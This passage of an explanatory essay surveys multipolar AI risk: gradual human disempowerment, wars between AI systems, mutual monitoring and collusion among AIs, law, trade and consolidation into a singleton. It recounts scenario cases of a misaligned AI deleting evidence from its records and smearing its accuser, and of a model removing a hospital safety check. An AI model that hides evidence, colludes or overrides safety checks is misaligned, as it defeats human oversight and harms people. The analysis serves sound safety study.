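People could also lose power gradually, without any AI planning it. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano described a world that gets steadily better at achieving whatever it can measure. AI can learn to raise profits or lower reported crime much more easily than it can learn to make lives go well or keep people safe. As the economy becomes too complicated for people to follow, they lose the ability to notice when the measured goals differ from what they want, and to correct it. Christiano added a more violent second stage, in which systems that seek influence behave well until a shock such as a war or natural disaster. Many of them then fail at the same time, when people can no longer manage without them.

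The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the economic version in a 2021 essay on multipolar failure. In his story, companies automate everything from factory work to top management and trade mainly with one another. Their production gradually uses up resources that people need to live, such as clean air and farmland. No single company is in charge, and stopping one does not help, because its competitors take its business. Examining each AI for a plan to take over might reveal nothing, since the harm comes from competition among them.

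A small difference in growth rates can change who controls such an economy. Suppose aligned AIs run 90 per cent of industry and grow by 40 per cent a year because they spend part of their output on people. Misaligned AIs run the other 10 per cent and grow by 50 per cent a year because they reinvest everything. The aligned share falls to 82 per cent after ten years, 50 per cent after 32 and 22 per cent after 50. If the same growth took a tenth of the time, the aligned AIs would lose their majority in just over three years. They could therefore lose an initial majority even if no system changes its goals or attacks another.

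Bostrom expects similar pressure on AI workers, who may have interests of their own. Owners would have a reason to keep copying digital workers until one more copy cost as much as it earned, which could leave huge numbers of them working constantly for bare subsistence. If one country passed laws to protect them, owners could quickly move the software to another. Solving this would require all the powers to coordinate, which they may be unable to do.

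Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the argument beyond the economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. This dependence gives people influence even where they have few formal rights. If AI can do the work, pay the taxes, fight the wars and produce the culture, institutions have less reason to serve people. People's loss of influence in one area can also speed up its loss in another, for example if automated companies use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation.

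States that rely on oil revenue are a partial test of this idea. Many of them depend little on taxes and give their citizens little say. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its people's labour to fund itself. However, Norway still had human politicians, voters and soldiers, a safeguard that gradual disempowerment could eventually remove too.

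### Wars between AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many systems depends on the AIs not fighting persistent wars, which could kill people neither side was trying to harm. Bostrom compares humanity to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by joining a strong coalition. Many were in the German lands, which lost perhaps a fifth or more of their population in the Thirty Years' War.

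Humanity would face the risk from a single system only once, but several systems could go to war in any year. Suppose a single system would give humanity a permanent 10 per cent chance of survival, while 20 independent systems would start with an 88 per cent chance because only one of them needs to defend humanity. If the 20 systems then had a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that killed everyone, they would remain the safer choice for about 216 years. If the yearly risk were 5 per cent, they would remain safer for only about 42 years. The safer choice therefore depends on whether the systems eventually make a lasting peace.

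Making every system loyal to its owner would not prevent such wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that aligning each AI separately is not enough, because well-meaning people are often drawn into conflicts and AIs acting for them could be too. Two governments might each order a loyal AI to prevent a surprise attack, and each AI might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Even simple programs can interact in ways their designers did not expect, as trading algorithms did in the American stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Exchanges could cancel some of those trades afterwards, which would not be possible with a missile strike.

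A single AI would not avoid these problems completely. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that it would still have to deal with people, institutions and simpler algorithms. If developers designed it as if it were alone, they would face those difficulties only after its release, when they are hardest to solve.

### Monitoring, law and trade

Optimists argue that many systems could keep one another honest. A conspiracy among 20 AIs fails if any of them reports it. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them do is only 36 per cent. People could lower that chance further by rewarding the first to confess. But if the 20 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that they all keep the secret stays at 95 per cent.

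Correlated mistakes also make AIs worse at judging one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The overrating was often greatest for models from the same company. A developer that wants an independent evaluation of its AI should therefore use a model that a different company trained in a different way.

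People also have to understand the result. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government has an aligned AI and a misaligned one test each other. The aligned AI correctly reports that the other is dangerous. But the misaligned AI has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own records and casts suspicion on its accuser, so human experts cannot be sure which to believe. The government still decides to shut down the more suspect AI. Mutual monitoring is thus useful even when it does not prove which AI is misaligned, provided that people are willing to act without certainty.

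Law might also protect people because AIs that trade with one another need property rights and enforceable contracts, and they may hesitate to rob humans if that would make every other owner fear for its property. Bostrom describes a hopeful version in which AIs compete for human customers and investors as companies do now, but he doubts that this would last without a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs. European colonial powers often respected one another's property while taking land from the peoples they colonised, and AIs could similarly agree on rules that protect only AIs.

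Trade has similar limits. People can profit from trading with a much more productive partner as long as it has better uses for its time, but their wages may not be enough to live on. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on worlds with several powers, Bostrom compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own capital, and even a small share of a rapidly growing economy could make them rich. Their survival would then depend on property law instead of their labour.

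Another advantage of having many systems is that when one developer's AI misbehaves, others can study what went wrong and train the next generation differently. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a commercial model removes a safety check from a hospital's software, and four patients die. The company then raises the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 4 to 9 per cent, and the public becomes much more alert to the danger. A single secret project might have learned the same lesson too late. But developers can learn from early failures only if those failures are small enough to survive and the AIs do not hide them.

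### Whether several powers would remain several

A world that begins with several AI powers may later have only one. In the same chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a second transition, in which a new breakthrough gives one power the decisive advantage that nobody gained from the first. His example is a world that first develops computer copies of human brains and later creates fully artificial superintelligence. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to secure its position. If so, the world will continue to have several powers only as long as none of them gains a decisive advantage.

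AI powers might also grow larger than human organisations can. Companies and empires become harder to manage as they expand, partly because employees and officials pursue their own interests. Bostrom notes that copies of one AI could share a goal and be willing to sacrifice themselves for it, which would remove much of this problem. A leading AI could then keep absorbing its rivals' business or territory well beyond the size at which a human organisation becomes inefficient.

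Weaker powers can respond by uniting against the leader. European states did so repeatedly against Louis XIV and Napoleon, and no state conquered the whole continent. But in ancient China, the state of Qin defeated its six main rivals one after another and ruled them all by 221 BC. Coalitions work best when their members recognise the danger early and trust one another enough to fight together. AIs may be better than kings at seeing the danger, but a leader could still offer some of them deals to stay out of the coalition, or finish its attack before the others had agreed on a plan.

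Several powers could also merge peacefully. Bostrom argues that a treaty would spare them wars and wasteful races to occupy space, but they would have to agree on how to divide the gains and enforce the treaty. They might build a new AI for that purpose, as the AIs in both scenarios do. The outcome would be a singleton, and the treaty's terms would determine whether people had any place in it. People would therefore have their best chance to influence those terms before AIs took over the negotiations.

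A longer interval gives people more time to do this, but its effect on the systems' alignment is less certain. Developers could learn from more generations of models, but they would also have longer to copy one another's methods, including any unnoticed flaws. Slow economic change would also weaken people's influence more over a longer interval. At the growth rates in the earlier example, the aligned AIs' share of industry would fall by 8 percentage points in ten years. A law that made every company spend the same proportion of its output on people would keep that share at 90 per cent, if governments passed it while they could still enforce it.
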